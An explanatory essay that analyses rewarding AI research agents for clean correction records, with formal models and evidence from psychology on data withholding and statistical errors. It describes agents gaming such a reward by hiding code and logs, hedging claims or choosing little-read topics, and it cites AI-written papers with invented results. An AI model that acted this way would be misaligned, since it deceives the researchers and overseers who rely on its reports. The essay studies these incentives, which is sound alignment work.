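# Rewarding AI research for surviving scrutiny, and the pull toward uncheckable claims

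## What does it mean to reward research for surviving scrutiny?

A research agent is an AI system that plans studies, runs them and writes them up with little human help. Companies and university groups have built a number of them since 2024, many for research on AI itself, where an experiment is a program that a computer can run unattended. Developers need a way to tell an agent's good research from its bad, and one option is to use the record of errors that other people later find. Work then counts as good unless someone has shown it to be wrong, leading to a correction or a retraction. A survival reward is any rule that rewards research for keeping a clean record. Its weakness is that research can keep a clean record by being hard to check as well as by being right.

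*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteers with peer review experience read 140 of them and were told to check the text against each paper's code, logs and raw output for invented results, nonexistent citations and similar failures. They reported such problems in 39 papers. Any one of the other 127 may have no reported problems because it has none, because the volunteers missed them, or because it was among the 26 papers they didn't read.

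A paper with a clean record may be correct, but it may also have gone unreviewed. Reviewers chose what to read according to their own fields and interests, and when the review period closed, 26 papers, a fifth of those with clean records, had no reviews.

Sometimes people check a paper but don't have the material that would show them the error. This doesn't explain the FARS papers well, since their reviewers had the files, but it fits a better-known case. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three AI-written manuscripts to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, enough for acceptance. The workshop reviewers wanted a clearer justification of the method, tests on other kinds of neural network and a wider range of tasks. When Yamada and colleagues checked the code themselves, they found that the training and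 test data overlapped by about 57%, so the test partly measured performance on examples the network had already seen. The reviewers had little chance of noticing this from a four-page manuscript.

A proof may also have no reported errors because nobody has found them yet. Until someone works through it, a flawed proof has the same blank record as a sound one. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes how researchers, most of them mathematicians, volunteered their time to work through difficult arguments after OpenAI had released them. By late August 2026, their archive held 18 assessments of individual chapters.

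### The terms

A flag is a recorded objection that a piece of research contains an error. Corrections, retractions, failed attempts to recompute a result and reviewers' findings are all flags. The objection may be mistaken, and some errors are never flagged.

The error probability, *e*, is the chance that a piece of research contains an error that matters to its conclusion. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that somebody finds and flags such an error, if there is one, within the period that counts. Better work lowers *e*. What moves *d* is a mixture of things about the paper and things about its readers, and an experiment by Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, gives a feel for how far it can move. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewing systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30; pooling every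 system's comments caught 93. For the same errors, then, *d* was 0.30, 0.71 or 0.93 depending on who was looking. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, places where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader should miss, such as a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. (Litvak did not count false alarms, and planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make, so the figures say little about *d* for ordinary papers.)

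Two components of *d* are checkability and attention. Checkability is how well a claim's wording and the evidence supplied with it let someone else find out whether it is wrong. Attention is how many competent people or programs examine the work. For example, a paper with complete code but no readers has high checkability and no attention.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit of two research systems that gives an idea of how much checkability helps. An auditor who had only the manuscript detected problems with 53.7% accuracy. Adding the workflow files raised accuracy to 81.5%.

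The FARS reviews give a small example of the effect of attention, though they involve ratings, not flags. No reviewer rated any paper above 6, the mark for acceptance, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Of the 45 papers with one reviewer, 14 averaged 6, compared with 2 of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers. Nothing suggests that the papers with one reviewer were so much better, and they had fewer chances to get a rating below 6.

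### Why a developer might want such a signal

Developers can grade a coding system by running its programs against a set of tests, but open-ended research has no such answer key. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) describe the aim as "the science got better" and note that there is no test for it. They say developers instead check whether the agent finished the task, whether the required files exist, whether the software passes its own tests, and how a language model rates the write-up. A study can do well on each of these and still be wrong. For example, a program may correctly compute an accuracy score on the wrong portion of the data. The difficulty affects evaluation as well as training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most evaluations of AI research also set tasks with a fixed metric, and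 they test agents on two questions that don't have one.

Repeating every experiment would be a more direct check, but it is slow and expensive, and in fields such as medicine it may be impossible to do by computer. Flags are easier to collect because other scientists already look for errors in work they rely on, and journals already publish the corrections. A developer who gathers those notices pays nothing extra for the checking. Flags can also catch mistakes that no one thought of when designing a test, which a fixed checklist cannot. A developer could choose flags for these reasons without wanting to encourage evasive research.

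### How a record becomes a reward

The most direct way to reward research for surviving scrutiny is reinforcement learning. A system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher numbers more likely. A bare survival reward would give a paper 1 if it had no flag at the end of some fixed period, whatever the reason, and 0 if it had one.

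A version of this that takes only minutes already exists. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write research plans. A grading model checked each plan against ten requirements specific to the research goal. For each requirement, it listed any breaches of seven general guidelines, such as overlooked flaws or insufficient detail. The plan earned credit for a requirement only if the grader listed no breaches, so training directly rewarded the absence of recorded objections. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the machine-learning goals they judged, which suggests the reward carried some information about quality. But it also made the plans much longer in early runs, because a longer plan touches more of the requirements, and Goel and colleagues had to impose a length limit.

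A developer can also use the record to filter what the model reads before training starts. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) taught a model to write papers from about 12,700 examples that machine-learning conferences had accepted, which roughly selects for work that passed review. Filtering out retracted papers would be the obvious next step, but *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that language models' training data still contains retracted science.

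Selection can also happen after training, among several drafts of the same work. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a critic program reviews the work at most stages of a project and accepts it, sends it back for refinement or discards it. A simulated peer reviewer then scores the manuscript, and the system runs further experiments to answer the objections until the score is high enough or the allowed rounds run out. This process favors work that satisfies the critics, without requiring a change to any model.

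Weng and colleagues had one model write three drafts of each paper and a second model score them as a conference reviewer would. They then trained the first model to prefer the highest-scoring draft to the lowest. To save time, they had the first model invent its experimental results. The simulated reviewer gave the resulting papers an average score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for preprints by human researchers. If a paper with made-up results can earn that score, the score mostly measures how the paper reads.

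Finally, people can use the record to choose which system to keep. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, used an automated reviewer to compare different configurations of their agent and different language models inside it. A laboratory choosing between two commercial agents could compare their histories of corrections in much the same way. If it chooses the agent with fewer flags, it is selecting for few flags, whether or not anybody wrote a reward function.

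### Quick flags and slow ones

The signals in these examples so far are all quick. An AI reviewer produces objections in the time it takes to run the program, and in Litvak's comparison they cost from less than a cent to about $50 per paper. That makes them practical for training, which may need scores for many thousands of attempts. They are limited, though, because the reviewer usually sees only what the writer provides.

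Corrections and retractions can draw on anything learned since publication, including the failure of later experiments, but they may take years, and most papers never receive one. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes marking AI research systems down for citing retracted papers as support without a warning, with a score of 1 for a system that never does so. Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly from the standard databases would often score about 0.998 anyway. Scores this close together would provide little signal for training. The proposal also does not assess whether a system's own papers hold up.

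Waiting for a slow signal is technically feasible. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains language models to forecast events and scores them once the events have resolved, with no human labelling. *FutureWorld* (2026) does something similar continuously, storing each prediction and filling in the reward when the outcome is known. Unlike a forecasting question, though, a paper has no set date on which the answer becomes known. If no one has flagged a problem after ten years, the result may be right or no one may have tested it, and the reward rule has to assign a value without knowing which.

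Developers have turned to citations as the slow signal. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a model to pick the more cited paper in each pair. They then used that model to train a second one that proposes research ideas, rewarding each idea by the share of rival ideas it beat in the first model's comparisons. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains an AI reviewer with the later citation counts of accepted papers, and *APRES* (2026) revises manuscripts against a list of criteria chosen because they predict citations. Like corrections, citations arrive late and come from the scientific community. But they measure use, and researchers can keep using a wrong result.

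A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no research agent trained on whether its own papers go uncorrected over the long run. This may be because most papers by research agents are less than two years old and have had little time to be corrected. As a result, no one has directly observed what a survival reward does to research. The case has to rest on a model of the incentives and on indirect evidence. Some of that evidence comes from human scientists, who have long worked under a loose version of this reward, and some comes from language models trained on similar rewards that arrive sooner.

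### Three ways of being hard to check

Withholding evidence is one way to lower *d* without changing *e*. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run for only 38%. An outsider can therefore read the code for most of these systems, but often can't establish how it produced the published result.

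Wording also affects whether a claim can be checked. If a paper says "The method raises accuracy by three points on this dataset", a sceptic knows what to run and what result would refute it. Almost any outcome is compatible with "The method can improve performance in many settings". Errors of wording also get past checks that catch factual errors. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people audited five finished AI-written papers by hand and found one wrong number among 618. They mostly found overreach, a sentence or two per paper that claimed more than the study had tested. Those claims were broad rather than vague, but a reader had to compare the sentence with the experiment to find them, whereas a program can compare a number with a results file.

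The last is to work where few people are looking. A paper on an obscure topic may state its claims exactly and include all its data, and its errors may still go unflagged because no competent reader has a reason to check them. If papers on neglected questions keep cleaner records, a rule that rewards clean records will favour neglected questions even if no agent intends it, much as it would favour missing data or claims hedged with "can".

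## Why would such a reward favour work that is hard to check?

Suppose, to begin with, that nobody ever flags a correct paper. A paper then gets a flag only if it contains an error (probability *e*) and someone finds it (probability *d*). The chance of both is *ed*, so a bare survival reward pays, on average,

1 − *ed*

A developer would rather pay for correctness, which is 1 − *e*. The difference shows up if the reward is written as a sum:

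1 − *ed* = (1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

Here 1 − *e* is the share of papers that are right, and *e*(1 − *d*) is the share that are wrong without anyone noticing. Both kinds of paper earn the same reward. Surviving scrutiny guarantees that a paper is right only if *d* is 1, meaning that someone catches every error.

### What a system gains from accuracy and from concealment

The reward is 1 − *ed*, so lowering the error rate *e* by a small amount raises the reward by *d* times that amount, and lowering the detection rate *d* by a small amount raises it by *e* times that amount. Suppose a system makes an error in 10% of its papers and readers find 60% of those errors. Cutting its error rate by one percentage point raises its survival rate by 0.6 of a point, while cutting the detection rate by one point raises it by only 0.1 of a point, so this system gains more by becoming more accurate.

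Suppose a system has errors in 30% of its papers, and readers find 10% of those errors. Lowering its error rate by one percentage point raises its reward by 0.1 points, while lowering the share of errors that readers find by one percentage point raises it by 0.3 points. So the systems with the most errors gain most from being hard to check. Once they are hard to check, the reward also gives them little incentive to make fewer errors, and none when readers find no errors (*d* = 0).

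This can lead systems with different starting points to different outcomes. Suppose training lowers *e* and *d* at speeds proportional to the reward each change brings, and that lowering either by a point is equally hard. Then *e*² − *d*² stays constant. The system that starts with *e* at 10% and *d* at 60% eliminates its errors, and readers could still find 59% of any it made. The system that starts with *e* at 30% and *d* at 10% reaches a detection rate of zero while 28% of its papers are still wrong, and after that the reward gives it no reason to change. These results depend heavily on the assumption that a point of either is equally hard to remove. If the changes are measured in halvings instead of points, both bring the same reward, since halving either *e* or *d* halves the flags. Which way a real system goes depends on which of the two is easier to lower.

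### Two systems compared

Call the more accurate system A and the other one B. Their numbers are invented, but they show how far survival and correctness can come apart. For every 100 papers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability, *e* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Detection probability, *d* | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Wrong papers | 10 | 30 |
| Flagged papers | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong papers nobody flags | 4 | 27 |
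| Papers that survive | 94 | 97 |
| Correct share of surviving papers | 96% | 72% |

B is wrong three times as often as A but survives scrutiny more often. If a laboratory compared 100 papers from each, it would see fewer flags on B's papers about four times in five.

Suppose instead that the laboratory starts with an equal share of each system and, every round, lets each system's share grow in proportion to its survival rate. The ratio of B to A then grows by a factor of 0.97/0.94, or about 1.03, per round. B's share is about 65% after 20 rounds and 96% after 100. Even if B starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after about 146 rounds.

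Over the 100 rounds from an equal start, the overall survival rate rises from 95.5% to 96.9%, while the share of papers that are correct falls from 80% to 71%. A developer who tracked only survival would think the research was improving. *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models scientists who must choose between producing findings and criticising other people's. It reaches a similar conclusion, that if nobody is detecting low-quality research, this may be because nobody is verifying it.

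### Selection without intent

The calculation uses only the survival rates, so B doesn't need to know that its work is hard to check, or want it to be. The two "systems" could also be two habits within one model, or two drafts of the same paper, one of which happens to leave out the code.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for this process in reinforcement learning. They take any property of a model's outputs that someone can score, which they call a trait, and ask how its average level *T* changes in one training step. For a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and the output, the change is

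Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is an output's score on the trait and *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplied that output's probability. It is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If the outputs that gain probability also tend to score high on the trait, the trait spreads, whether or not the reward mentions it. Suppose half of a model's drafts are open, like A's papers, and half are closed, like B's, and that each draft's probability grows in proportion to its survival. The covariance is then 0.008, so one round takes the closed drafts from 50% to 50.8%.

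Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small language models. In one experiment, they trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs where the training suggestions had been right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. This didn't happen when they had been right 25% of the time or less. The models were small and there were few runs, and Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes between checkpoints and doesn't forecast a whole training run. But the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can produce a habit that nobody asked for. Deferring to the suggestions raised the reward only when the suggestions were good, whereas a low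 *d* raises it wherever there are errors to find.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how reinforcement learning shifts a language model among competing solutions. The equation has "replicator-like dynamics", the mathematical form of the share calculation for A and B. It implies that a correct but less general approach can lose share.

Selection can spread a trait only if it is already present. Hard-to-check writing probably is, because research agents start from language models trained on many papers, including vague ones and ones without data. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can sometimes raise performance more by selecting among a model's existing strategies than by improving them, and that it can lead a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems. If the same holds for research,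 an agent might learn to write openly on questions it usually gets right and vaguely on the others, since the gain from a lower *d* is proportional to *e*.

### A simulation of careless laboratories

The best-known model of this kind of selection is about human scientists. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. None of them cheats. Each has a level of effort, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower output. Old laboratories close, and each new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories, with small random changes. Positive results on new hypotheses can always be published, and negative ones never can.

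Effort collapsed in the simulation, where one new hypothesis in ten is true and a laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. With these values, the model's formulas give a false share of about 36% among positive findings on new hypotheses at the starting level of effort, and about 88% at the lowest.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. To find out why, they compared a fixed group of careful laboratories with a fixed group of careless ones. With enough replication, the careful group could earn more on average, but some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the highest totals. A rule that copies only the top performers therefore copies those careless laboratories. A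 developer who runs many research agents and keeps the one with the best record is using much the same rule.

The simulation only partly applies to a survival reward. Its laboratories are rewarded for publishing more, and Smaldino and McElreath expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort means more output. A reward for the fraction of papers that survive needn't meet either condition, though a reward summed over papers would restore the pressure to publish more. In the later *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) relax the assumption about negative results and ask how common or prestigious such results would have to be to slow the decline.

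More importantly, the laboratories can't influence who checks them. Replicators pick their targets at random, so every published finding is equally likely to be checked. The simulation therefore supports the claim that careless work can spread without anyone intending it, even under harsh penalties, when checking is patchy. It doesn't test whether work also becomes harder to check, because *d* doesn't evolve.

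### False alarms

So far only wrong papers have attracted flags, but readers sometimes flag correct ones too. Let *f* be the chance that they flag a paper that is correct. The reward becomes

1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose readers wrongly flag 2% of correct papers when the data and code are open, and none when they are closed, because critics then have nothing to misread. A system that never makes an error would survive 98% of the time if it worked openly and 100% of the time if it didn't, so even this system would gain two percentage points by hiding its work. If it worked openly, it would only just beat B, which survives 97% of the time with 30% of its papers wrong. If the false-alarm rate for open work rose above 3%, it would score lower than B.

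False alarms also weaken the reward for accuracy. Once its error is removed, a paper no longer risks a justified flag, but like every correct paper, it now risks a false one. Cutting *e* therefore raises the expected reward by *d* − *f* per unit instead of *d*. If readers flagged right and wrong papers equally often, being more accurate would not raise the reward.

Like mistaken objections, corrections of harmless slips can flag work that is basically sound, since *e* counts only errors that matter to a paper's conclusion. The bad-science simulation received one such correction. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), a programmer rebuilt the model from its published description, in a different programming language and without looking at the original code. Four of the five figures of results matched. The fifth showed how often laboratories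 replicate earlier work. In the rebuilt version, unlike the original, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies and then declined. Comparing the two programs showed that they differed because the original kept using the replication rate that every laboratory had at the start, instead of each laboratory's own current rate.

The conclusions stood, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a formal correction. Under a reward for survival alone, their paper would now score 0. It would probably have a cleaner record if they had been less open. Without the original code, the replication would have produced one figure that didn't match, and nobody could have told which program had the error.

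### When the researcher responds to the reward

Selection can change a population without changing its members, but training also changes the research agent itself. Economists have long studied how people redirect their effort when someone pays them for only part of their work.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Another example is a builder remodeling a house, where the owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, any bonus for punctuality draws all of the builder's effort to finishing on time, and the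 best contract is a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that effort moves freely between tasks and that the builder will do some work without a bonus.

Under a survival reward, the developer measures flags. Accuracy is like attention to detail in the builder example, except that it affects the measurement a little, in proportion to *d*. Unlike the builder, an agent can also make the measurement less reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider this only in passing. In a footnote, they suppose that a worker can spend resources manipulating the measure, and they conclude that the employer should weaken the incentive until the waste balances the gain in real work. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving students answers to questions on a state test.

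In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says that one of the main lessons of 25 years' work on incentives is that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional. He also explains the informativeness principle, which bears directly on clean records. Under this principle, an extra signal improves a contract if and only if it carries information about what the worker did that the existing measure doesn't provide.

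If there are no false alarms, a correct paper is 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely as a wrong one to have a clean record. That is 2.5 times for system A and 1.1 times for system B. A clean record is therefore useful evidence that A's paper is correct and almost no evidence that B's is, yet a reward based only on survival is the same for both. By Holmström's principle, using information about how closely anyone looked should improve the contract. Corrections for unequal scrutiny are an attempt to use that information.

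### Effort when checking is rare

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model an author who splits one unit of effort between making claims true and making the paper look good. They write *e* for the effort spent on truth. To avoid confusion with error, call it *t*, and call the return on it *g*(*t*). The author chooses *t* to maximise

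*g*(*t*) + (1 − *q*)*γ*(1 − *t*)

Here *q* is the chance that reviewers obtain real evidence about the claims, and *γ* measures how well polish works when they don't. Effort on truth has diminishing returns, so each additional bit adds less to *g*. At the best split, a little more truth earns exactly as much as a little more polish:

*g*′(*t*) = (1 − *q*)*γ*

When verification becomes rarer, the right-hand side grows and the author moves effort from truth to polish. If (1 − *q*)*γ* is at least as large as *g*′(0), the author does best by putting no effort into truth. For example, let *g*(*t*) = 2*t* − *t*² and *γ* = 2. The best *t* then equals *q*, so if reviewers verify the author's claims half the time, the author puts half the effort into truth.

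The author can't choose *q* in this model. It depends on how many claims arrive, how much work it takes to get decisive evidence about each, and how much checking the reviewers can do. If they can check a third of the claims, *q* is one third for everyone. An author who submits more papers lowers it slightly for the whole venue. You et al. add that a venue's scores may still track quality well after authors have lost the incentive to work on truth, so a good reputation doesn't prove that the incentives are sound.

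Now let the author influence *q* for one paper, perhaps by leaving out the code. Lowering *q* by a small amount raises the author's payoff by *γ*(1 − *t*) times that amount. This gain is zero for an author who puts all their effort into truth, and it grows with reliance on polish. A lower *q* also makes polish more attractive, which increases the benefit of lowering *q* again. In the numerical example, if lowering *q* carries no penalty, the author ends up at *q* = 0 and *t* = 0 with a payoff of 2, compared with 1.25 when reviewers verify half the time and 1 when they always do.

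The same loop appears in 1 − *ed*. A lower *d* makes accuracy less valuable, and more errors make a lower *d* more valuable. Letting the author choose also affects which remedies would work. You et al. want to expand the capacity for checking, with AI tools that run a paper's code and with random audits. This helps when reviewers lack time, but it does much less when a paper gives them nothing to run, unless the audit can demand the missing material.

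An older model, in *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011), does let scientists affect how closely others check their work through the kind of research they choose. A scientist picks either radical or incremental research and may fake the result if the project fails. After publication, a reader decides whether checking is worth the trouble. Fraud can be more common in incremental work yet come to light less often, because readers gain less from exposing it. In one numerical example, the scientist chooses radical work, readers check some of what is published, and the chance of publishing a faked paper is about 9%. When the rewards for incremental work go up, the scientist switches to it, readers check nothing, and the chance of publishing a faked paper rises to 12%.

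Making research easier to check may not help either. Lacetera and Zirulia prove that this can increase undetected fraud only if the scientist switches to a different type of research. In another of their examples, both radical and incremental work become easier to check, the scientist moves from radical to incremental work, and undetected fraud rises from 24% to 27%.

The model is about deliberate fraud and assumes that any check finds it, so the percentages don't apply to honest error. Unlike 1 − *ed*, though, the model accounts for readers looking harder where they expect cheating. If readers of AI research learned that B's papers were often wrong, and found it worthwhile to say so, B's detection rate would go up. A good reputation can lower detection. In the model, readers check famous scientists less because they expect them to succeed, and famous scientists fake results more often. A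 research agent with a long clean record might also be checked less, and its *d* would then fall without any change in its work.

### When the pull disappears

If other people fix *d*, an agent can raise its reward only by making fewer errors. A developer can partly fix *d* by setting the research question and using a common form of reinforcement learning, which Soubki and colleagues used, that scores each attempt only against other attempts at the same task. The agent then gains nothing by looking for a neglected topic, but it can still affect *d* through its wording and its choice of which files to supply.

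*d* must be outside the agent's control and also the same for everything being compared. If it varies, selection will still favour systems that happened to be assigned to little-read topics. Even when *d* is equal for all, a low *d* weakens the reward for accuracy. If readers find one error in ten, removing ten errors prevents one flag on average.

The pull also disappears when concealment takes more effort than its reward justifies. System A gains more for its effort by improving accuracy, unless a point of accuracy takes more than six times as much effort as a point of concealment. System B gains more from concealment, unless a point of it takes more than three times as much effort as a point of accuracy. An AI agent can leave out a file or write "may" with almost no effort, whereas improving accuracy often means running more experiments, so the difference in effort probably favours concealment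 for many agents.

However, clear code and complete logs also help an agent find its own mistakes, so keeping them lowers *e* while raising *d*. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, when effort on one task makes another easier, rewarding the measured task does less harm to the other and may help it. A developer could measure how much an agent benefits from its own records. But an agent could also keep full logs for its own use and publish none of them.

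Finally, reviewers can flag a paper just because evidence is missing. Suppose A and B can each work openly, with *d* = 0.60, or close their work, with *d* = 0.10, and set false alarms aside. A survives 94% of the time when open and 99% when closed, so closing stops helping A once reviewers flag about 5% of closed papers for being closed. B survives 82% of the time when open and 97% when closed, so reviewers would have to flag about 15%. The more errors a system makes, the stronger the presumption against missing evidence has to be. A developer who doesn't know a system's error rate would have to set the presumption for the most error-prone system it might plausibly face, which would penalise accurate systems that have a good reason to withhold data, such as patient privacy.

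## Do researchers who make more errors withhold their data?

If researchers with error-prone work gain the most when it is hard to check, they should be especially reluctant to share their data. Psychology is a good field for testing this because authors in the journals of the American Psychological Association (APA) sign a contract promising to give their data to colleagues who want to verify a result, and many of them don't keep to it.

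*Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) compared papers whose authors had shared their data with papers whose authors hadn't. It drew on requests from the summer of 2005, when a team led by Wicherts asked for the data behind 141 recent papers in four APA journals to see how much outliers affected the results. Only 27% of the authors contacted sent any.

The comparison covers 49 of these papers, from two journals, one on personality and social psychology and one on learning, memory and cognition. Authors in these journals had shared data more often than the others, and none had refused because of ethics, ownership or an ongoing project, which rules out some of the innocent reasons for refusing. Twenty-one sets of authors had sent data. Of the other 28, 13 never replied, three said they had lost the data or had no time to prepare them, and 12 promised data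 but had sent none six years later, though nobody had reminded them.

### Errors that show in the text

Nobody can look for errors in data they don't have. Wicherts and colleagues got around this by looking for errors that a reader can find in the printed text. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, who later repeated the study, give this example of a reported result:

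*F*(1, 88) = 3.07, *p* = .02

*F* is a test statistic that here measures how large an effect is compared with the random variation in the data. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which depend on how many groups and participants the study had. Together with *F*, they determine the *p*-value, the chance of getting an *F* of at least 3.07 if there were no real effect. Anyone can enter the three numbers in a spreadsheet and find that *p* is .083, not .02. Psychologists usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05, so the printed value makes this result look significant when it isn't.

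Wicherts and colleagues allowed for rounding when they checked *p*-values. A printed *t* of 2.3 with 15 degrees of freedom could stand for anything from 2.25 to 2.35, so they accepted any *p*-value from .033 to .040. They also had five students, who didn't know which authors had shared their data, extract 495 of the statistics again. This revealed three minor mistakes in Wicherts and colleagues' own records.

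The 49 papers reported 1,148 significant results, and 49 of those results had a *p*-value that didn't match the test. In 47 cases the printed value was too small, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Papers without shared data contained 51% of the results but 36 of the 49 errors, so 6.1% of their results had errors, compared with 2.3% in the other papers.

Ten of the errors, in seven papers, turned a nonsignificant result into a significant one, and none of those papers' authors had shared data. If seven papers were drawn at random from the 49, all seven would come from the 28 without shared data about 1.4% of the time. Adding the 0.1% chance that all seven would come from the other 21 gives *p* = .015, the Fisher exact test result that Wicherts and colleagues report.

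For errors of every size they used a regression, because papers with more results have more chances to get one wrong. The fitted model is

ln(expected errors) = −2.76 − 0.83 × *shared* + 4.39 × √(mean *p*) + 0.85 × ln(number of results)

where *shared* is 1 if the authors sent data and 0 if they didn't. Subtracting 0.83 from a logarithm is the same as multiplying the original number by *e*^−0.83, or about 0.44 (this *e* is the mathematical constant, not the error probability). Take a paper with 25 significant results and a mean *p*-value of .01. The model expects about 1.5 errors if the authors withheld their data and 0.66 if they shared them. In other words, papers with shared data had 56% fewer errors than similar papers without.

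Much of this difference comes from a few papers. In Wicherts and colleagues' list of errors per paper, the seven papers with a serious error, all without data, account for 22 of the 49 errors. The other 21 papers without data had 14 errors, and the 21 papers with data had 13. Excluding papers because they contain errors is bound to narrow the gap, so this doesn't refute the finding. But the result might have looked quite different if two or three of those seven authors had shared their data.

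The papers without data also had weaker evidence. Among their significant results, 16.7% had a *p*-value between .03 and .05, compared with 9.1% in the papers with data. A result that close to the threshold may stop being significant if someone removes an outlier or chooses another reasonable analysis. Researchers who withheld data therefore had more to lose from a reanalysis, even if they had made no mistakes.

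### Larger samples

Claesen and colleagues needed to know who had shared data in 2005 to check the analysis, but an ethics committee had barred the original team from publishing that information. Wicherts sent them the data, along with analysis code they hadn't asked for. They got the same coefficient, −0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.55 to −0.11. The interval corresponds to a ratio of error rates between 0.21 and 0.90, so even the original data were compatible with a small difference.

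They then tried 32 reasonable versions of the regression, and sharing had a significant effect in 24. The result depended mainly on how they estimated the uncertainty. The effect was significant in all 16 versions that used the original method, but in only 8 of the 16 that used a more standard one.

The method of finding errors mattered more. When Claesen and colleagues replaced the hand-checked errors with those flagged by statcheck, a program that finds test results in a paper's text and recomputes the *p*-values, the coefficient changed sign, to +0.25 (*p* = .61). Some of the flagged errors were false alarms, because statcheck missed statistical corrections and one-sided tests that a human reader would notice, so the reversal doesn't show that the original count was wrong. But among the results that both methods covered, they disagreed about only 27, in a handful of papers, and those disagreements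 were enough to move the coefficient from −0.77 to +0.41.

For a new test, Claesen and colleagues used another team's data requests for 394 papers published in 2012 in four different APA journals. This time 38% of authors shared their data. Statcheck found 3,175 significant results in 286 of the papers, and Claesen's team checked by hand every error the program reported. Papers with shared data had about 17% fewer errors (coefficient −0.18, interval −0.64 to 0.27), a difference that could easily be chance.

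Before that, Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues (2017), including Wicherts, had used statcheck to make three comparisons in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*. They looked at whether authors had published their data with the paper, and did not request data from anyone.

The first comparison used two journals on decision making, one of which began encouraging authors to submit data in 2011. Nearly all the papers with data came from that journal. The program read its articles as web pages and the other journal's as PDFs, so a difference between papers with and without data could come from the file formats. The second used psychology papers from the PLOS journals and from *Frontiers in Psychology*. It was by far the largest, with 52,376 results, though fewer than one paper in ten had open data. The third used *Psychological Science*, which since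 2014 has awarded badges to papers with open data, open materials or a plan registered in advance.

The table gives each estimate as a ratio. A ratio below 1 means fewer errors in the papers with shared data (or, in the last row, with any badge). Nuijten and colleagues modelled odds instead of rates, but the two are close when errors are this uncommon.

| Comparison | Papers with results | Ratio of errors | 95% interval |
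|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, papers from 2004 | 49 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Requests, papers from 2012 | 286 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.31 |
| Open data, decision-making journals | 498 | 1.35 | 0.93 to 1.96 |
| Open data, PLOS and *Frontiers* | 4,017 | 1.06 | 0.85 to 1.31 |
| Badges, *Psychological Science* | 426 | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |

Three of the four later intervals exclude the original ratio of 0.44. The interval for badges just includes it, but the estimate for the open-data badge alone was too unstable to support a conclusion. Its coefficient went from −1.60 for papers from 2014 to +0.29 for papers from 2016. An effect as large as the one first reported is therefore unlikely to hold generally.

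There may still be a smaller effect, at least for data requests. The estimates from the two studies of requests differ by 0.65 on the log scale, with a standard error of about 0.44, so they don't clearly conflict. Their average, giving more weight to the more precise estimate, is a ratio of about 0.70, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.02. First reports of an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true ratio is probably closer to 1, if there is a difference at all.

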